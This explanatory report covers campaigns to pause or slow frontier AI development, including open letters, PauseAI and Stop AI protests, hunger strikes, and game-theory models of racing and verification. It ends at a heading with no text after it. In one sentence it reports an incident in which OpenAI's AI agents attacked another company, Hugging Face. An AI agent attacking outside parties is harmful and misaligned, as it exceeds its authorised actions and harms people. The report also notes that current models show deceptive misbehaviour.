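# Campaigns to stop or slow frontier AI development, and what they have achieved

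## What the campaigns demand and how pressure could work

In campaigns to stop or slow frontier AI, activists, AI company employees, voters, local residents and litigants try to make firms or governments hold back the building of more powerful AI systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the firms that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaigns took shape in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht.

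### What the firms do and why it looks like a race

A frontier firm trains a model by running a learning procedure over huge amounts of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips. It then sells access to the model and starts work on the next one. The firm's compute consists of the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) lists three uses for compute: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to do harm. All three use the same chips, so devoting more compute to safety leaves less for developing the next model or serving customers.

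The models now do part of this work themselves. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software in May. The essay said Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger successors. By September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this process was starting across the industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

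Campaigners call AI development a race because how fast each firm wants to go depends on how fast the others are going. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes the race to the far higher price that the best model can command over the second best, and to the strategic gains that countries expect from being in front. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that also blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the unwillingness of any firm to slow down alone.

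### Two firms and a promise

Firms that would all prefer to stop can still keep going. In a simple example, two firms each choose whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 3, since they keep their present business and avoid the risks of the next model. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. The table lists firm A's result first.

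| | Firm B stops | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm A expects firm B to stop, racing gives A a payoff of 4 and stopping gives it 3, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 1 and stopping gives it 0, so A still races. B reasons the same way, so each firm ends up with 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

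A promise alone does not help. If A says "I will stop if you stop" and B agrees, each firm still gets 4 from racing secretly and only 3 from keeping its promise (the left-hand column). Checking can make the promise hold. Let p be the probability that a cheat is caught in time, and suppose that a firm which catches its rival goes back to racing, which leaves both with 1. Cheating then yields 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, or 4 − 3p on average. Keeping the promise yields 3, so it is the better choice only when p is above one third. Cheating yields an average of 3.4 at p = 0.2, so a firm will cheat, but only 2.5 at p = 0.5, so it will not.

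One third is lower than most people would guess, but a fuller version of the game gives a similar threshold. Gan modeled two rival countries with payoffs in the same order: 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for a kept agreement, 1.0 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. In that model, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%. In general, the threshold equals the extra gain from undetected cheating divided by what a cheat loses by being caught, which is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) in the example above.

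In Gan's model, monitoring at the deterrence threshold removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Neither side will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Checks also have to get quicker during a pause, because the stock of chips keeps growing and a secret programme can use them. Gan illustrates this with assumed values, not forecasts. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in, and the agreement would stop being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects the other to race has no reason to hold back.

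Nobody has a figure for how likely a violation is to be detected in practice. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Engineers and policy researchers have a growing list of possible checks, from counting chips to protecting whistleblowers. *Verification* here means any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, as in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That paper sets the demanding goal that a prohibited training run should take a violator more than a hundred times as long. One check that has entered the political debate is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a firm. Such access bears on the lag before rivals can see a firm's newest systems. *Cooperating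 against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economics paper, models this lag and finds that the longer it lasts, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival sees anything.

This argument depends on the payoffs, which some researchers dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its advocates suppose. If racing alone in the example were worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, a firm that expects its rival to stop would prefer to stop too (3 against 2), while a firm that expects its rival to race would still race (1 against 0). Both firms stopping and both firms racing would then be stable outcomes,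 and which one they reached would depend on trust. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and add that if the feared loss is larger still, each state does best to stop whatever the other does. They concede that the room for a moratorium on these grounds looks limited at present. Two of them are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a moratorium.

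The executives' public statements fit the trust version fairly well. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with that exchange. In the paper's model, when monitoring is imperfect and each firm sees too high a chance that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop together.

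*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such a contest. Its 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, which brought a better immediate payoff but increased the chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. They were more likely to do so if their opponent just had and, to a lesser degree, if they were falling behind. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the setback hit only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that everyone shares. Still, the experiment gives campaigners some reason to doubt that warnings alone will slow a firm whose rival is speeding up.

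### The range of demands

The mildest demand is for disclosure. Under it, firms could build what they like as long as they publish risk assessments, report incidents or tell the government what they are training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessment rules for models on sale, and that in June 2026 it went further by releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, alongside an essay by Amodei.

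Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei and the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California use the word in this sense. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by five state legislators, calls on the firms to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and to let third parties verify it. The employees who signed the July petition asked for less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

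A conditional pause is a firm's promise to stop building more powerful models if every other major developer credibly does the same. It is an offer to move from payoffs of 1 each to 3 each, and the firm that makes it gives up nothing until the others accept. The protest group Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI lab to make this promise (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Anthropic has come close. It wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so, but this depends on verification systems that do not yet exist.

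An unconditional pause is a temporary stop to training models more capable than those that exist. PauseAI is its best-known advocate, but the group's written proposal is stricter. PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters (adjustable numbers), if its training took over 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. Frontier models passed that threshold long ago, so the rule would now bar firms from training even replacements for the models they already sell. PauseAI wants a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, because it does not expect any country or company to hold back alone for long. It also says the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the stop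 would be permanent.

The most extreme demands are for bans. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can happen safely, along with strong public support. Superintelligence is AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks, but definitions vary. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, mean a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The proposed ban would end once its conditions were met, although people often describe it as permanent. The activist group Stop AI does demand a permanent ban, and applies it to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. It also wants OpenAI shut down.

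This order runs from the lightest restriction to the most lasting one, but the demands would not always affect firms in that order. PauseAI's rule would stop work at every frontier firm immediately, while a ban on superintelligence might let them train several more generations of models, depending on the threshold the law set.

Opponents object to all the stronger demands. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the public would lose its benefits. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Other critics want restraint but distrust its new advocates. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all.

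### The levers

A campaign could also change the payoffs in the two-firm example by imposing a penalty c on any firm that races, whatever its rival does. Racing alone is then worth 4 − c and racing together 1 − c. Once c exceeds 1, stopping beats racing in both cases, and neither firm needs to trust or watch the other. A smaller penalty still helps because it lowers the detection threshold from one third to (1 − c)/3. If c is 0.4, a one-in-five chance of being caught is enough. But the penalty has to apply to both firms. If only A faces a penalty above 1, A stops while B races alone and gets 4. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one lab would change little besides which lab is in the lead.

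Pressure through a company's reputation, staff or customers usually works on one firm at a time. Protests and open letters can embarrass a company. They may also affect each other through what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most disruptive groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Employees can refuse work or leave, and recruits can choose another firm. Amodei, who is not a neutral source, reports that when candidates tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always take an interest in it. To put pressure on all the firms at once, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop advancing AI for some months, but only once enough colleagues at every frontier lab had signed. Customers can cancel subscriptions, but if they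 switch to another frontier firm, they are still funding frontier development.

A town or county can limit the supply of compute by refusing to permit a data centre or by imposing a moratorium, a legal suspension, on building any. (Proposals to suspend state AI laws are also called moratoriums.) The developer may then build elsewhere. PauseAI focuses on a narrower part of the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC's machines, so PauseAI believes that a stop at any of the three would halt the industry.

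Legislation can bind every firm in a jurisdiction at once, as the example requires, but it does not bind foreign rivals unless a treaty covers them. In the United States, a state law also risks federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Elections decide who writes the laws, and much of the money spent on them passes through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and AI companies and their investors can fund them as easily as campaigners can. Litigants can ask a court to award damages or order a firm to stop, but they need a legal claim that fits the case, and the process often takes years.

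### Judging whether a campaign worked

Here, a concession means a change in what a firm or government says, promises or does that matches a campaign's demand, whatever caused the change. Showing that the campaign caused it requires more evidence, and the same five tests apply to every case.

A firm's change is evidence that pressure worked only if it follows a public demand and matches it. Hiring more safety researchers, for example, does not meet a demand for a pause. Even a matching change can mislead if the firm helped to shape the demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company helped to shape the wording of the July employee petition, so OpenAI's later support for it is weak evidence of pressure from employees.

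The next test is whether the decision-maker named the campaign as a reason. When Amodei came out for slower progress in September 2026, he gave as his reasons the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. He did not mention protesters. This test is useful but can mislead in both directions, because an executive may not want to admit giving way to protesters, and a politician may thank a movement for something already decided.

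Changes that campaigners seek may also have other causes. To explain the change of mood in 2026, Axios points to a series of disclosures by AI firms, including Anthropic's announcement in April that an unreleased model had found security flaws undetected for nearly two decades. Commercial interest could also explain it. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for it to slow down, and the leading firm has less to fear from a general slowdown than its rivals do. A campaign's success also depends on whether the change lasts, because a firm can withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

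The size of a result matters as much as its cause. Press coverage and signatures are forms of attention, and Hassabis's "I think so" is a statement without a commitment. A voluntary promise gives outsiders something to hold a firm to, and a binding rule adds a penalty for breaking it. The strongest result would be a measurable slowdown in development. One rough measure comes from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, based on the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, that length was doubling about every four months by mid-2026, compared with every seven months earlier. If a campaign had slowed the frontier, the doubling time should be longer. But even a real pause might show up only faintly. Under Gan's model, chips keep accumulating while training is halted, so a firm that restarts with more of them moves faster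 than before. A one-year halt in training would then delay later models by less than a year, unless it also covered the building of data centres.

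## Open letters calling for a pause or a ban

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

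FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Under the proposal, labs and outside experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Governments would set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make firms liable for harm. Firms could keep selling their existing models and working to make them more accurate and reliable.

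The letter never defined its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4." Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run, but gave no number. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known exactly where the threshold was.

The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Bengio and Russell. By the end of March, FLI had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among them. Some early names were false because the letter had leaked onto social media before its release, and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

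No lab announced a pause. Over the six months, according to Gizmodo (2023), Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Meta released several models, and OpenAI announced that its GPT model would handle speech and images. Musk founded a rival AI company, xAI, four months after signing.

Little of this clearly broke the terms of the letter, though. The letter allowed investment, new features and catching up with GPT-4, which Meta was reportedly trying to do. Because the cap was set at GPT-4's level, it applied first to OpenAI, which had no training run to stop. At an event at MIT in April, Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. So OpenAI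 may have come close to doing what the letter asked, but for its own reasons, without a public promise and with nobody checking.

Some of the letter's backers had not expected more. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, said in a September interview that he had never expected an immediate pause either, and that the main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). That goal is convenient to name after the stated one has failed, but the letter could plausibly have met it.

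### From extinction risk to a prohibition

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who head three of the firms that the pause letter had asked to pause, signed the statement. So did Bill Gates, who had declined to sign the pause letter.

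They could all sign because signing did not commit them to any action. Altman had wanted more technical nuance in the pause letter, and Fortune (2023) remarked that a 22-word statement hardly provided it. The Center said it wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their worry. A chief executive could endorse that and still approve new training runs. The statement was still useful to campaigners, who could now cite the builders of the technology on its dangers.

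FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 again made a demand, and a much larger one. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The ban had no time limit, no computing threshold and no body to decide when those conditions were met.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also defined superintelligence in two ways. The page carrying its *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, outperforming all humans at "most" such tasks, which would stop firms sooner. Russell, who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium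 in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, though other signatories may have thought they were signing a ban.

The signatories were an unusually broad group. Those on the right included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, were among the first to sign. The announcement named no head of a frontier firm.

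The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives conflicting counts of the statement's signatures. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's main site gives 134,015, the same number it showed in February. Even the lower count is more than twice that of the 2023 letter.

FLI released a poll of American adults alongside the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark claimed from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the other 95% may include people who want ordinary safety rules or have no opinion. The 64% figure is the better measure of support for FLI's demand.

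In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Tegmark and FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre signed a letter about that company alone, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using safety as a brand, and urge people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". They do not ask for a pause, but in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre separately called on Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Not every signatory would agree with him, since one of them, Guillaume Verdon, is best known for founding a movement to speed AI up.

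### The objections, and how well the replies hold up

The most common objection is that rival countries would carry on. FLI answered in 2023 that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is reasonable for a six-month pause. In Gan's example, the trailing country starts 12 months behind, so the leader would still be ahead at the end. But the answer doesn't work for a prohibition without an end date, which needs China to stop as well. Tegmark thinks China would, because the Communist Party wants to stay in control and would not let a Chinese company build something able to overthrow it. Aguirre points out that Beijing already makes chatbots pass an approval process before release. Both arguments show that China can restrain its own firms when it wants to, but neither shows whether it would hold back a technology that it expected to bring military or economic advantage.

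A pause or ban could also delay medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. FLI replies that specialised tools can do the work in medicine and energy without superintelligence. If that is wrong, a long ban would lead to preventable deaths.

The safety gain needed to justify a pause depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause would then result in 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. If the pause also lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, so it would be worth it. A 20-year ban would result in 20 million preventable deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least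 0.25 percentage points to make up for them. These numbers are invented, and they leave out future generations, whom many advocates of a pause care about most. Still, a short pause needs only a small gain in safety to justify it, but it does net harm if it brings no gain.

A third objection is that nobody could verify a pause. The letter called for a verifiable one but didn't say how to verify it. Tegmark later suggested starting with the hardware. Few companies make the chips, and the largest data centres draw so much power that they are visible from space, so governments could require sellers to know their big customers. But in the same interview he said it must be physically possible to match GPT-4 with far less hardware, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore become less effective as methods improved.

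FLI's favourite precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA experiments over safety fears agreed on rules for resuming the work. But those scientists did not have investors waiting for a product, so the conference is a weak guide to what AI companies would do.

In September 2026, while calling for slower progress, Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei now thinks an extra year or two, if spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), could greatly reduce the risk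 of disaster.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, but most of what FLI wanted done in the six months, such as writing safety rules, training auditors and setting up a regulator, did not require a dangerous model to study. Amodei's present plan relies on embedded evaluators, and on coordination between companies that he says will need government support. Work on both could have started in 2023, although six months would not have been enough, as FLI admitted at the time. Waiting until the models are worth studying also means acting when they are more dangerous and the firms have far more money at stake.

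Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Other critics accused them of exaggerating what chatbots could do and distracting attention from harms such as bias. FLI replied that it worked on those harms too.

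### From the letters to hearings, summits and bills

In its six-month review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), FLI took credit for a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but they also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed many politicians by itself. In the same review, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

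The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 is the best place to look for the letter's influence, because Marcus testified there beside Altman. Fortune (2023) described Marcus as one of the experts who had called for a pause. According to the official record (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Neither Marcus nor Altman asked for a pause in reply. Marcus wanted money for safety research, a monitoring agency that could recall products, and a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Altman proposed safety tests, independent audits, and an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

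Altman's list is weak evidence that the letter changed OpenAI's position. It resembles the regulators and audits proposed in the letter, but OpenAI was already leaning that way. The letter quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that independent review might become important before the training of future systems.

That autumn Aguirre called the British government's AI safety summit, due in November, the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios noted that this was already a softer goal than a six-month pause. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter, was by then running the British government's AI taskforce, so people who shared the letter's concerns had official influence. There is no comparable evidence that the letter caused the summit. In March 2024, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024) still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race".

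The letters' clearest written trace is in the findings of a draft bill from March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the 2023 letter at length, including its call for a government moratorium, and then the 2025 statement. He cites both, along with remarks by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as evidence that experts want a halt. The findings explain the bill but are not binding, and the bill would suspend the building of AI data centres, which neither letter had proposed. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills against superintelligence itself, as the 2025 signatories had asked.

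Some campaigners now plan from the start how to get signatures to legislators. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, from online video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, is collecting signatures for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It asks for each signer's postal code so that the signature can go to the right representative, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

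The letters probably made it easier to talk about stopping. Tegmark recalls that before March 2023 people kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and within ten weeks the heads of three leading labs had signed a warning about extinction. There is no evidence that any firm changed what it built. When Amodei came to support slowing down, he linked to the 2023 letter as an early version of the idea but dismissed it in the same sentence.

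## Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Far fewer people have protested outside the AI firms' offices than have signed open letters, which take a minute to sign and carry little risk. A few have been jailed or gone on hunger strike. The table compares the main groups.

| | Demand | Tactics | Size | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (2023) | A global pause on advanced general-purpose AI, backed by a treaty | Lawful marches, letters, meetings with politicians | Branches in more than 15 countries; about 300 people at its largest march, with allies | Under $600,000 in three years, by its own account |
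| Stop AI (2024) | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI | Blocking OpenAI's doors, then using the trial for publicity | About 20 people at its press events | Unknown |
| Hunger strikers (September 2025) | An end to AI development (at Anthropic); a conditional pause (at Google DeepMind) | Fasting outside the offices | A handful | Unknown |
| Stop the AI Race (2026) | A promise by every major lab's chief executive to pause if all the others do | Marches from one firm's office to the next | A few dozen to the low hundreds | Unknown |

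### PauseAI's search for voters

PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI US, led by the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own funding.

In their fundraising essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and Fournes explain the thinking behind the marches. They argue that politicians already get good briefings on AI risk but hear almost nothing about it from voters. A member of the European Parliament may fully believe a briefing and still do nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting. PauseAI wants to get more voters to raise the issue. Its leaders say they met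 this problem at a conference they held in the Parliament in February 2026, where one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that leaders respond to movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a legislator cares less about how well constituents argue than about how many of them write and whether they will remember the issue at the next election. A march shows how many supporters a movement has. PauseAI also wants its branches in place before any AI disaster, because a shock can bring a rush of recruits that only an existing organisation can use. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause itself as a means of preventing a catastrophe. They chose it because a movement needs one clear demand, and would back something else if it looked more likely to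 work.

The argument is plausible, but one politician's remark is weak evidence for it. A politician who asks for more public support may be politely saying no, and the only real test is whether such politicians act once the support appears. PauseAI has so far had too few supporters to find out. Its $600,000 works out at roughly $13,000 per country per year, and its leaders warned that the money would run out in October 2026.

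On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and several allies marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. About half of them came through Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harms from existing AI products, so perhaps 150 turned out mainly for a pause. The marchers wanted chief executives to say publicly that they would support a pause. They also complained that the British government had promised to prioritise AI safety but had produced no legislation, "not even a consultation".

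PauseAI's best claim to have changed a firm's behaviour rests on an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which more than 60 British politicians signed in August 2025. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. Most campaigns in this field cannot point to a change that both followed and matched their complaint. But there is no sign that Google gave the letter as its reason, and it may have planned to grant access anyway. The politicians had also asked only that the company keep its word on testing, which would not have slowed the next model.

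### A blockade, a trial and seven days in jail

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI. They wanted to block doors and accept arrest, which PauseAI forbids, and Elmore says she expelled them. Most of Stop AI's members had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

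In its best-known blockade, on 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices shut and several members sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed OpenAI's work.

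The defendants didn't deny what they had done. They wanted a trial, which Stop AI said would be the first time ordinary jurors considered whether AI might wipe out humanity. In November 2025 a member of the defendants' legal team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed the subpoena in December.

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The offer to let her protest on the pavement probably made this defence harder, since she could have continued there legally. About 20 supporters came to a press conference before the hearing, and Gazetteer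 SF was the only news outlet to attend.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four misdemeanour counts, despite expert testimony from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said that the judge then dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines that she could work off through 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her term on 14 August 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

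The trial let Stop AI make its case in court and brought it some coverage abroad, but OpenAI made no concession. The jurors had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law, so their verdict is weak evidence of what they thought of the extinction argument. Kaufmyn, who said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", now wants to persuade the city's supervisors, starting with an old acquaintance.

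Other protesters have used civil disobedience. In August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before police removed 13 of them, as Wilkins reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

### The hunger strikes and Hassabis's answer

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a fast outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, admit that AI could threaten human existence and call for an end to its development. He gave up after 30 days without a reply, saying his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had already largely made the admission in 2023 by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. A meeting would have been easy for Anthropic to arrange, but ending development would have meant giving up its main business.

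The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London the same month, with a much smaller demand. He wanted Hassabis to commit publicly to a conditional pause.

At Davos four months later, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked about a joint pause, and organisers have claimed this as a result of the protests. His answer followed the fast and was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no record of him citing the strikers as a reason. He had talked for years about wanting researchers to cooperate internationally as AGI approached, so he might well have given the same answer without the hunger strike. The fast may have made interviewers more likely to ask the question, but nobody has shown that.

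His answer also fell short of the promise Trazzi wanted, since Google could train its next model the following day without contradicting it. Amodei's agreement at Davos was no firmer. In its later written answer, which Sloan quotes, Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise, left itself free to slow down without pausing, and made any slowdown conditional on first having a system to ensure that nobody uses it to get ahead in secret. Anthropic did say that it would help build such a system.

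Altman's public warnings have been less specific. On its page for the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the campaign group Irreplaceable quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and must avoid it. That concern could justify a pause, but he didn't say there whether OpenAI would join one.

Campaigners have still made use of Hassabis's answer at Davos. A month later, PauseAI told the press that he "would support a pause in principle", and the London marchers called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to take the same position. PauseAI's wording makes his position sound firmer than it was because it leaves out the condition that everyone else must pause too.

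### What the conditional pause would commit anyone to

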